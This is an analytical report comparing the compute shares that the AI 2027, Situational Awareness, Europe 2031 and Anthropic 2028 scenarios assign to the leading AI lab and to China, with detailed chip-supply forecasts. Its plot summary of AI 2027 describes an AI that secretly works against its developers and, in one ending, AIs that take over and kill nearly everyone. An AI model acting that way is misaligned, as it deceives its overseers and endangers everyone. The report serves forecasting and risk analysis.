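# Compute shares assumed for the leading AI lab and for China in the takeover scenarios of 2024 and 2025

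## What the scenarios describe and how a share of compute is measured

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how artificial intelligence might escape human control by 2030. By August 2027 in the scenario, the leading American AI company has 20% of the world's AI computing power, China's national project has 10%, and all American companies together, including the leader, have 70%. These shares matter because computing power limits how fast a company can improve its AI, even once AI does most of the research. The leader's margin over its nearest rival then determines whether it can pause without being overtaken when its newest system looks dangerous. Among the related scenarios from 2024 and 2025, *AI 2027* is the most explicit about its shares, which come from a chip forecast published by one of its authors.

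### The scenario and its authors

*AI 2027* is a narrative forecast, a prediction written as a story, and it gives one date and one quantity where an ordinary forecast would give a range. Its authors started from the present, wrote one period at a time, and asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and began again. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

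Readers can check a concrete story later, but telling only one makes that path look like the expected one. Since November 2025, a note in the online edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has said that the authors thought 2027 the single most likely year for AI of human-level generality, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also regard their forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, which includes the August 2027 compute shares.

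Five people wrote AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, that predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen is a former AI safety researcher. Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard, wrote the chip forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable.

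The plot follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI to automate AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next. China steals one of these models, gathers the country's researchers and chips around a fictional company called DeepCent, and races to catch up. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest AI is working against them, while DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the AI, and the story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts it down and humans stay in control.

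### AI compute, the H100-equivalent and the world stock

"Compute" means processing capacity. AI compute is the capacity of chips suited to training and running advanced AI models, which excludes the ordinary processors in laptops and most servers. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses two thresholds to define these chips. A chip must score at least 4,000 on "total processing performance", a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. That score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres must also be at least 4. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800 on the first measure and 19.4 on the second. As a rule of thumb, Dean counts any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100.

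AI chips differ too much in power for a simple count to mean anything, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (performance of one chip ÷ performance of one H100)

Nvidia's later B200 performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as the H100, so 400,000 B200s equal 1 million H100e. Dean measures performance by the export-rule score. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, instead uses a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, which makes one of Google's TPUv7 chips worth about 2.3 H100s. The two measures should give nearly the same answer for most recent chips.

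Both rest on peak speed, which is a real limitation. Running a finished model (inference) depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory, which H100e does not measure. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a period in which compute measured by 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A fleet of new chips can therefore do more inference than a fleet of old chips with the same H100e figure. H100e also ignores how well the chips work together. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention this for China, whose chips in the story are weaker on average and of mixed types, so DeepCent's handicap is at first larger than its H100e count implies.

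The world stock is all the AI compute available at a given date. Analysts estimate it from chip production and sales because nobody can count it directly. Dean put it at about 10 million H100e in March 2025, and Epoch AI's total for chips sold by the end of 2025 is about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), with data from 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. The missing early years hardly matter, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock. Smaller designers are also missing, which makes the total a little too low and every share calculated from it a little too high.

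### Why one company has several shares

A measured share of compute depends most on whether it is an ownership share, the fraction of the world stock that a company or country owns, or a usage share, the fraction it uses, whether it owns or rents the chips. Most leading AI companies rent their chips from cloud firms, and Epoch AI's ownership data credit a rented chip to the firm that owns it. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI owned almost none, though it was among the heaviest users.

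The 20% in *AI 2027* is a usage share. According to a footnote to the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has access to this compute "in collaboration with a large cloud compute provider". Dean projects that at the end of 2027 the leading company will own about 6% of compute and use 20%. Checking the scenario against ownership data would therefore make it look wrong by a wide margin, regardless of actual use.

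Sales figures also run ahead of the compute in operation, because chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The hardware still has to reach a data centre and be installed. CoreWeave, a cloud firm that specialises in AI, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. The delay has a large effect because the stock of AI compute is growing fast. It tripled during 2025, so a large part of it was always new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 with about 16 million operating if the delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two, which would mean that 40% of the AI compute ever sold was not yet running.

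A lab's share also depends on what the compute is used for. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but roughly half of Google's capacity went to its cloud business, and part of the rest ran services such as video and advertisement recommendations. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's most advanced models, used slightly under half of Google's total. Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but it is unclear which of the two had more for advanced AI.

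The same distinction changes China's figure even more. Dean estimates that China used 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024, but only a fifth of this went to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can do. This puts China's share at 3% on the narrower definition.

### A worked example: OpenAI at the end of 2025

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch AI converts this into about 1.7 million H100e, using the power draw of Nvidia's chips and a guess at the mix of chip models. A second estimate, based on the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and plausible rental prices, is broadly similar. Even so, Epoch AI calls its estimates for individual developers more tentative than its usual data.

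The figure omits the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. OpenAI does not control these chips but takes part of the revenue, so there is a case for counting them. Epoch AI thinks they would add around 25% to OpenAI's total, and 50% at most. The table shows each version of OpenAI's compute divided by each version of the world stock.

| What counts as OpenAI's compute | Share of 20 million H100e sold | Share of 16 million operating | Share of 12 million operating |
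|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres it rents: 1.7 million | 8.5% | 11% | 14% |
| With Microsoft's service, likely size: 2.1 million | 11% | 13% | 18% |
| With Microsoft's service, upper bound: 2.6 million | 13% | 16% | 21% |

Measured by ownership, the company's share would be close to zero. Depending on how its share is measured, then, one company on one date can have almost none of the world's AI compute or slightly more than the 20% that *AI 2027* gives for August 2027, and there is some argument for every figure in between.

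OpenAI used 11% to 14% of the world's working AI compute, because its 1.7 million H100e were all operating and the world total of operating chips was 12 or 16 million. For a comparison with *AI 2027*, 8.5% is the better figure, because a fair test of Dean's forecast has to repeat his method. Dean counts all the chips produced, including those still waiting to be installed, and for the end of 2024 he divides OpenAI's 460,000 rented H100s by that larger total to get about 5%.

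OpenAI's share rises again if the total includes only advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic has at least 1 million H100e, xAI has 600,000 to 700,000, and the AI divisions of Google and Meta together have roughly 15% of the world total. If 16 million H100e were operating worldwide, these four developers and OpenAI would have about 6 million, and OpenAI would have between a quarter and a third of that. The calculation is rough and leaves out Chinese developers, but it is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a company dominates AI.

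Until recently, researchers had to piece together such usage figures company by company. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* announced a dataset of the compute that five leading developers use, which adds to the older datasets on sales and ownership.

### Shares of the world and ratios between rivals

*AI 2027* sometimes expresses a compute advantage as a share of the world stock and sometimes as a ratio between two rivals. A footnote for February 2027 uses only ratios, giving OpenBrain twice DeepCent's compute and the other American companies combined five times DeepCent's. If DeepCent has 10% of the world stock, OpenBrain has 20% and the other American companies have 50%, which matches the 70% total for the United States in August. Neither the United States nor China holds the remaining 20%.

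The ratio of two rivals' shares is easier to measure than the shares themselves in that it doesn't depend on the size of the world stock. OpenBrain's 20% divided by DeepCent's 10% is 2. Analysts can count either chips sold or chips operating and get the same ratio, as long as both rivals take about equally long to install them.

The American lead over China is 7 to 1 between the countries but only 2 to 1 between their leading projects, because China puts nearly all its chips behind one project while the American chips are divided among competitors. The scenario can use the same 10% figure for both China and DeepCent, as it does in August 2027, only because of this pooling.

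Shares and ratios can also change separately. Early in the slowdown ending, in November 2027, the US government merges the other leading American AI projects into OpenBrain, whose share rises from 20% to 50%. AI Futures Project describes the result as a "5x advantage in compute" over DeepCent. The merger adds no new chips and China still has its 10%, but the ratio rises from 2 to 5. If both projects had instead bought chips from the rest of the world until they held 30% and 15%, both shares would have grown by half and the ratio would still be 2.

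The ratio between the two projects' compute matters most for the speed of the race. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, "mainly due to the compute deficit". The projects' shares of world compute determine how much is left for everyone else. Two projects with 2% and 1% of the world's AI compute would also have a ratio of 2 to 1, but a third developer could overtake either one by renting some of the remaining 97%.

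## The shares each scenario gives the leading lab and China

*AI 2027* gives percentages for OpenBrain and China at only a few dates. Chip counts and power figures elsewhere in the text fill some of the gaps, though they don't always agree with the percentages. The table below puts these figures next to an earlier forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), and two later ones from 2026, the scenario *Europe 2031* and Anthropic's *2028*. Aschenbrenner covers compute in the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*.

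A stated share is a percentage that appears in the scenario's text. A derived share is calculated from other numbers, usually by dividing a chip count by the world stock at that date. "Absent" means that the text supports neither. The derived shares for *AI 2027* use the world stock from Dean's forecast: 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027, with steady percentage growth in between.

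| Scenario and date | Leading lab's share | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, mid-2025 | Absent | 12% (derived) |
| *AI 2027*, late 2025 | 14% (derived) | Absent |
| *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | Absent | About 12% (stated) |
| *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | 16% of power (derived) | Absent |
| *AI 2027*, August 2027 | 20% (stated) | 10% (stated) |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, November 2027 | 50% (stated) | 10% (derived) |
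| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | 1%, largest cluster only (derived) | Absent from the chapter |
| *Situational Awareness*, 2026 | 2%, largest cluster only (derived) | Absent from the chapter |
| *Situational Awareness*, 2028 | 5%, largest cluster only (derived) | Absent from the chapter |
| *Europe 2031*, 2026 | Absent from the forecast | About 11% of power, 5% of H100e (both stated) |
| *Europe 2031*, 2031 | Absent from the forecast | 15% of power (stated), 7% of H100e (derived) |
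| Anthropic's *2028*, with tighter export controls | Absent from the summary | At most 8% (derived) |

The table leaves out three other takeover stories from 2025: Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, and the story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These stories may still contain compute figures.

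### OpenBrain's share in AI 2027

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion by late 2025 on a network of data centres with 2.5 million H100e and 2 gigawatts of power. Those 2.5 million H100e are 14% of Dean's estimate of the world stock. Dean's table of training runs gives the leading company only 9%, or about 1.6 million H100e, between July 2025 and February 2026. OpenBrain therefore starts with a share well above the one in the forecast that the scenario is based on.

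The two estimates are closer by the end of 2026. In the web edition's figures for that year, from the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain has 6 of the world's 38 gigawatts of AI power, or 16%. Dean's figure is 14% for the twelve months to March 2027. Power share is a reasonable substitute for compute share here because OpenBrain's chips should be about as efficient as the average, or slightly better.

The same figures are less convincing for whole countries. In them, 33 of the 38 gigawatts, or 87%, are in the United States, but American companies have only 70% of the world's compute in August 2027. In February 2027 the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), the secured site where China gathers its AI chips, draws 2 gigawatts and holds 40% of the country's AI compute. At the same efficiency, all of China's chips would need 5 gigawatts. That is all the power outside the United States, so none would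 be left for the other countries, which together have 20% of world compute six months later.

The 20% stated for August 2027 is also slightly early. Dean's table gives the leading company 16% from March to August and 18% from August to December, and its share reaches 20% only at the end of the year. The difference of two to four percentage points is small for a forecast this uncertain, but it favours OpenBrain in the month when the story compares the company with China.

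In a footnote for September 2027, the AI Futures Project gives "the project" 100 million H100e. That is more than the whole world has at that point in Dean's forecast, and exactly the world total he projects for the end of the year, so the footnote probably uses the wrong figure. With 20% of the world stock, OpenBrain would have about 15 million. The mistake affects the plot, because the footnote also says that a large part of this cluster trains OpenBrain's newest model in about three weeks. On a cluster of 15 million H100e, the same training would take nearly seven times as long, or about 20 weeks.

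In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a 50% share after the November merger, in which five trailing companies sell it most of their compute. This share first appears in August 2027, in a White House contingency plan to take over the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals. AI 2027 does not give OpenBrain the full American 70% because the other 20% sits in small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to secure. China's 10% after the merger is derived from OpenBrain's fivefold advantage over DeepCent.

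The race ending, in which AI takes over, has no merger and gives no further shares, so the August figures are the last available for that branch.

### China's share in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project states that China has "about 12%" of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. A footnote gives China's chip count as 3 million H100e, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. Dividing these counts by Dean's figures for the world stock gives 11% for mid-2026 and 12% for mid-2025, close to the stated share.

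The figures fit less well in August 2027, when the stated share is 10%. By then the CDZ has 5 million H100e, which a footnote describes as 60% of China's compute, so China has about 8.3 million in total. Dean's world stock for the middle of that month would be about 71 million, which puts China at 12%. This is consistent with his projection that China's share will hardly change through the end of 2027. The chip counts therefore don't clearly support the story's drop from 12% to 10%.

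DeepCent's own share is lower than China's. According to the main text, "almost all" of China's compute is working for DeepCent in August 2027, but the footnote adds only another 15% to the 60% in the CDZ, for a total of 75%. If China has 10% of the world's compute, DeepCent has 7.5%, and OpenBrain's lead over it is 2.7 to 1 rather than 2 to 1. If China has 12%, DeepCent has 9%, and the ratio falls back to 2.2. The two discrepancies largely cancel each other out, so the 2-to-1 ratio holds up better than either of the percentages it is based on.

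### Situational Awareness: one cluster instead of a company

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts the size of the largest training cluster, a group of connected chips that trains a single model. He estimates that the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 10,000 H100e. From there he extends the trend in training compute, which roughly triples every year. This gives 100,000 H100e in 2024, 1 million in 2026, 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030. At one kilowatt per H100e, the 2030 cluster would need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of what American power stations produce today. He calls these "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations".

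He expects worldwide investment to double every year and to buy a growing number of chips. Shipments rise in his forecast from 5–10 million H100e in 2024 to tens of millions in 2026, about 100 million in 2028 and many hundreds of millions in 2030. In 2024 these chips took up 5% to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. By 2028 they would need all of its current advanced capacity, and by 2030 four times as much.

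The world stock of AI compute is the running total of yearly shipments. Starting from Dean's estimate of 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, and assuming steady growth between Aschenbrenner's dates, the stock would reach 90 to 120 million by the end of 2027. Dean, writing ten months later and working from the supply chain instead of investment, projected 100 million, which is within that range.

The largest cluster in Situational Awareness would be about 1% of this stock in 2024, 2% in 2026 and 5% in 2028. Its share rises because the cluster triples each year while total investment doubles. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to consolidation, with a few leading labs replacing the many companies that could afford a frontier cluster in 2024. A share that rises from 1% to 5% in four years grows about 1.5-fold per year, the same rate at which Dean expects the leading company's share to grow.

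These percentages are much lower than OpenBrain's, but a lab has more compute than its largest training cluster. Aschenbrenner notes that Meta had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters and needed most of the others to run its products. He expects running models to take up "a strong majority" of AI chips in general. If the largest cluster is less than half of the compute its lab uses, the lab's share in 2028 would be above 10%. It might match OpenBrain's 20%, but the chapter doesn't give enough information to tell.

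The timing of the largest projects differs more clearly. Aschenbrenner mentions reports that Microsoft and OpenAI planned a $100 billion cluster for 2028, whereas OpenBrain has spent that much by late 2025. OpenBrain's 2.5 million H100e are also two and a half times what Aschenbrenner expects the largest cluster to have in 2026. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a cluster, because OpenBrain's chips are spread over many sites across the country. Aschenbrenner considers whether labs can train one model across distant sites a key uncertainty, since finding power for a single giant site is so difficult.

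The chapter doesn't count Chinese chips or give a figure for Chinese AI power or investment, so China's share can't be derived from it. It mentions China as a place where stolen AI models might end up. Aschenbrenner's worry about foreign data centres concerns those in the Middle East, which he fears governments there could seize. If an American lab moved its computing there, its usage share would stay the same, but the amount of compute in the United States would fall. This difference also matters for *Europe 2031*.

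### Europe 2031: gigawatts and H100e

*Europe 2031* is a scenario about Europe's position in AI, with a compute forecast that builds on Dean's. World capacity grows from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Annual growth slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The forecast divides this capacity by region but gives no figure for any single company.

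In the default scenario, China's share rises from about 11% in 2026 to 15% in 2031. In 2031, the United States has just under 70%, Europe just over 5% and the rest of the world about 11%. The increase for China follows work by the AI Futures Project that was unpublished at the time. This suggests that the group, which was behind *AI 2027*, no longer expected China to lose ground as it does in that story.

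China's 11% in 2026 is a share of electrical power, so it isn't directly comparable with the 12% in *AI 2027*, which is measured in H100e. Chinese chips do less computing per watt, and a note to *Europe 2031* puts China's share at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e. That is less than half the share in *AI 2027*. Some of this gap may be due to ownership, since the power figure comes from Epoch AI's data on who owns chips, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

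The two percentages imply that Chinese chips need about 2.5 times as much power as chips elsewhere to do the same computing. *AI 2027* implies a smaller gap. Its CDZ needs 1 kilowatt per H100e in February 2027, which is 1.4 times the world average of 0.7 in Dean's forecast for the end of 2026. If the gap in *Europe 2031* stayed constant, China's 15% of power in 2031 would amount to about 7% of H100e. That share would depend on whether Chinese or American chips improved faster.

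The forecast uses gigawatts because governments plan power grids in gigawatts and because Europe and the United States run the same hardware. That choice is reasonable for a study of Europe, but it makes the forecast's numbers a poor guide to the balance between the United States and China.

The American shares in *Europe 2031* and *AI 2027* are almost equal but measure different things. *Europe 2031* counts all data centres in Europe as European compute, including those that American companies build there. The 70% in *AI 2027* is the share that belongs to American companies, wherever their chips are. American companies in *Europe 2031* could therefore well control more than 70%.

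In an epilogue, a more ambitious Europe triples its share of compute to 15% by 2031. The forecast assumes that chip factories are already working close to capacity, so one region can gain share only if others lose it. The United States would lose about 9 percentage points and China only about 1.5, because China is already moving away from Western chips.

### Anthropic's 2028: export controls and an 11-to-1 lead

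Anthropic published its two scenarios in May 2026 to argue for tighter American controls on chip exports to China. In the first, the United States closes loopholes in the controls and stops Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. American AI then leads by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the second, the United States does neither, and Chinese companies catch up with American ones or even overtake them. The danger in both is that an authoritarian government might lead in AI, not the AI takeover in *AI 2027*, though Anthropic also argues that a close race would make companies less careful about safety.

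The summary of the scenarios gives the lead in months, not as shares of world compute, but the discussion around it has two figures for the compute gap. One is that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period if Nvidia's more than doubled. The comparison leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, which would make the American lead larger. It also leaves out the chips that China imports or smuggles, which in *AI 2027* make up nearly half of China's new compute in the year to mid-2026.

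The other figure, which compares whole countries, is an estimate cited by Anthropic that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. China's share would then be at most 8%, and it would be that high only if no other country had any AI compute. If the United States had 70%, as in *AI 2027*, China would have about 6%. The American lead is 7 to 1 in *AI 2027* and less than 5 to 1 by 2031 in *Europe 2031*, measured in power.

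Anthropic has a commercial interest in the tighter controls it recommends, because they would hold back the Chinese labs it competes with. But its figures come from outside analyses, and the 11-to-1 estimate is not extreme compared with recent data. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and *Europe 2031* gives China 5%, which implies an American lead in ownership of at least 14 to 1 even without new controls. Anthropic's estimate may be lower because it is about access to compute, which would include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

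## Projecting the world's stock of AI chips

Dean forecasts the world stock with a model of the chip supply chain, in which the stock grows about 2.25-fold a year and reaches 100 million H100e in December 2027. Nearly all the derived shares for *AI 2027* use this forecast as their denominator. Dean calls this part of his work "uncertain but informed" and largely independent of how AI develops in the story, so readers can check it against chip sales whether or not the rest comes true.

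### From chip area to H100e

The model splits the growth of computing power into two parts. Chip efficiency, the processing performance of a given area of silicon, improves 1.35-fold a year. Chip output, measured as the total area of AI chips made in a year, grows 1.65-fold. Multiplying the two gives 2.23, or roughly 2.25. This is the growth rate of yearly production, but a stock that consists mostly of recent chips soon grows at about the same rate.

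Dean measures area in H100-sized chips, so a chip with twice the silicon of an H100 counts as two. His table for 2023 to 2027 is as follows.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced (H100-sized chips) | 3 million | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Average efficiency (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Output in the year (H100e) | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
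| World stock at year's end (H100e) | 4 million | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

For 2027, 25 million H100-sized chips times an efficiency of 2.4 gives an output of 60 million H100e. Adding the 40 million from the end of 2026 gives a stock of 100 million. The other years work the same way, apart from rounding. All five years of output plus the 2 million H100e that he assumes existed before 2023 add up to 105 million, slightly more than the final stock. This is probably because he assumes that chips last about four years, so the oldest ones drop out.

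The efficiency rate extends a historical trend that Epoch AI measured, and Dean checks it against Nvidia's product plans. The H100 performs about 1 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. For Rubin, the generation he expected to be in wide use in 2027, he projected 6 quadrillion. But a Rubin chip would have 2.4 times the silicon area of an H100, so the gain per unit of area is 6 ÷ 2.4 = 2.5-fold over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

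The trend alone would bring average efficiency to 2.2 in 2027. The table has 2.4 because he expects AI to help the leading companies design specialised chips by then. That adds about 5 million H100e to the year's output, so about 5% of the 100 million depends on the scenario's story.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Making an AI chip takes three main inputs, and the scarcest limits output. A factory prints processors on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cuts them apart. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that supply the processor with data. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit.

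Dean thought wafers were plentiful. He estimated that TSMC made about 2.5 million wafers in 2023 on the two production processes suited to AI chips. At 28 working H100-sized chips per wafer, that was enough for 70 million chips, and AI used about 3% of that capacity. The 25 million chips in his table for 2027 would need only 36% of it, even if TSMC built no new factories. He also cited reports that TSMC sometimes ran these lines at as little as 70% of capacity.

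Packaging and memory were much tighter. AI chips already used most of TSMC's capacity for its packaging technique, CoWoS, so little could be diverted from other products. According to reports at the time, CoWoS capacity and HBM production each expanded about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024. For the following years, TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, projected 1.6-fold growth in demand. Dean thought both companies were being cautious, and instead assumed that capacity would double every year.

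He then divided this growth by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to make. Packaging has to move towards stacking parts vertically, and HBM stacks grow from 8 layers to 12 and then 16. More units fail, and the companies have to convert production lines. Doubling capacity then gives only 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as many good chips, which he rounded to 1.65. He gave reasons for this cut but no calculation behind the 1.2. The result is close to the 1.6 that the companies had announced, because his optimism about capacity and his allowance for difficulty nearly cancel out.

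Later figures support the doubling for 2025 but not for 2026. Epoch AI's dataset on chip components puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. A year's output depends on the average capacity during that year. If capacity rose steadily between the midpoints of these ranges, the average grew 2.1-fold in 2025 and 1.6-fold in 2026.

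HBM followed much the same path. The memory maker Micron put the whole market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, a 1.9-fold increase, although dollar sales also rise when prices do. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates reach $11.2 billion for the last quarter of 2025, so the market would have grown by more than 25% in 2026 even if sales had stayed at that level. VoxBooster, a website that collects AI statistics, gives $54.6 billion for 2026, or 1.6 times the 2025 figure. It also lists CoWoS capacity as heading for 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. VoxBooster is a weaker source because it compiles figures second-hand, but the difference shows how uncertain the packaging figures still are.

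Wafer supply has grown faster than the roughly 15% a year of new capacity that Dean mentioned. Epoch AI's estimates, based on TSMC's revenue, total about 2.2 million suitable wafers in 2024 and 3.4 million in 2025, an increase of about half. Some of that increase may have come from production lines that had been idle rather than from new capacity.

AI's share of chip manufacturing has grown too. Enverus, an energy analytics firm, estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) layer passes in 2025. EUV machines print the finest layers of a chip, one per pass. The estimate suggests less slack than in 2023, when AI used 3% of TSMC's wafers, although the two shares measure different things. Enverus still considers packaging the main near-term bottleneck.

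Dean expects wafer supply to limit chip output after 2027, slowing its growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. *Europe 2031* forecasts a similar slowdown and assumes about 700 EUV machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031, not far above the 370 gigawatts the scenario projects for the world in 2031. The wafer limit hardly affects the August 2027 shares, because output in the model grows at the faster rate until the end of that year.

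### The forecast for 2025 against chip sales

Epoch AI's sales data put the world's stock at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, while Dean projected 18 million. Sales are a better comparison than the 12 to 16 million H100e in operation, because his total includes chips not yet installed. If anything, sales slightly understate production. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia still had about 700,000 unsold H200s, each as fast as one H100.

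The 20 million figure is an estimate. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for a single chip model in a single quarter mostly extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Nvidia's chips are the best documented, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts them at more than 13 million H100e. Epoch AI checks its estimates against Nvidia's own disclosures, which list 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the B200's through October 2025. Counting each newer chip as 2.5 H100e gives 11.5 million H100e, and two more months of sales would bring the total to about 13 million. The estimate for Amazon's chips is the least certain.

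The forecast was only 10% too low, partly by luck, because two larger errors offset each other. Dean's estimate of the stock started too high and then grew too slowly. If the stock tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, it was about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024, compared with Dean's 8.5 million. The gap is wider at the end of 2023, when Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 1.6 million and Dean's figure is 4 million.

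Most of that early gap comes from older chips. Dean assumed 2 million H100e from before 2023, whereas Epoch AI's data start in 2022 and include less than 0.3 million for that year. Some of the older chips he assumed may well have existed. The rest comes mainly from Google's chips. The two sources nearly agree on Nvidia's shipments in 2023, at 1.2 and 1.1 million H100e, but Dean adds 0.8 million from other makers, mostly Google, while Epoch AI includes only about 0.2 million from Google.

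An error in the growth rate compounds every year, while one in the starting stock matters less as new chips are added. Dean's yearly output rises 2.2-fold from 2024 to 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that new compute rose 2.7-fold. The 1.2 cut could account for the whole difference, because without it, doubled capacity times the 1.35-fold efficiency gain gives 2.7. With only one year of data, this may be a coincidence. The efficiency assumption seems to have held. A B200 has 2.5 times the performance of an H100 on twice the area, or 1.25 times per unit of area, close to his 2025 average of 1.22. This suggests he underestimated chip output.

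### Is 40 million too low for the end of 2026?

The forecast of 40 million H100e by the end of 2026 now looks too low. In the last quarter of 2025, the five largest chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100e, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Four more quarters at that level would add 18 million and bring the stock to 38 million, close to the forecast even without any growth in sales.

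Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute over one year is close to that. The table below compares several ways to project the stock from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The packaging rows start from the 13.3 million H100e of new chips that Epoch AI's figures imply for 2025, and assume that average efficiency again improves 1.35-fold.

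| Assumption for 2026 | World stock at the end of 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Sales stay at the level of late 2025 | 38 million |
| Dean's forecast of April 2025 | 40 million |
| Output follows CoWoS capacity, with the 1.2 cut | 44 million |
| Output follows CoWoS capacity, without the cut | 48 million |
| Quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold over the year | 53 million |
| The stock triples, as in 2025 | 60 million |

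The 53 million is based on the most recent data. The packaging method without the cut would also give 53 million if VoxBooster's higher capacity figures were right. The 60 million comes from a May 2026 projection by Epoch AI, which expected growth similar to 2025's. A note to that projection gives a wider range of two- to threefold growth, or 40 to 60 million, which puts Dean's number at the bottom of the range.

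Shipments of Google's chips are consistent with the faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview reports that Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about twice what Google's chips contributed in the last quarter of 2025. Spending is also ahead of Dean's projection of $600 billion for AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected investment to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026. Some of that money pays for higher prices rather than more chips, since the cost of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of the year.

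The main reason for caution is that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin chips by July 2026, so the average efficiency of its chips may have improved by less than usual this year. Epoch AI also sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin.

If the stock reaches 53 million H100e, about 42 million will be in operation with an installation delay of one quarter, or 33 million with a delay of two. Forty million would then be a fair estimate of the working compute at the end of 2026, which matters more than the total stock for what AI companies can do.

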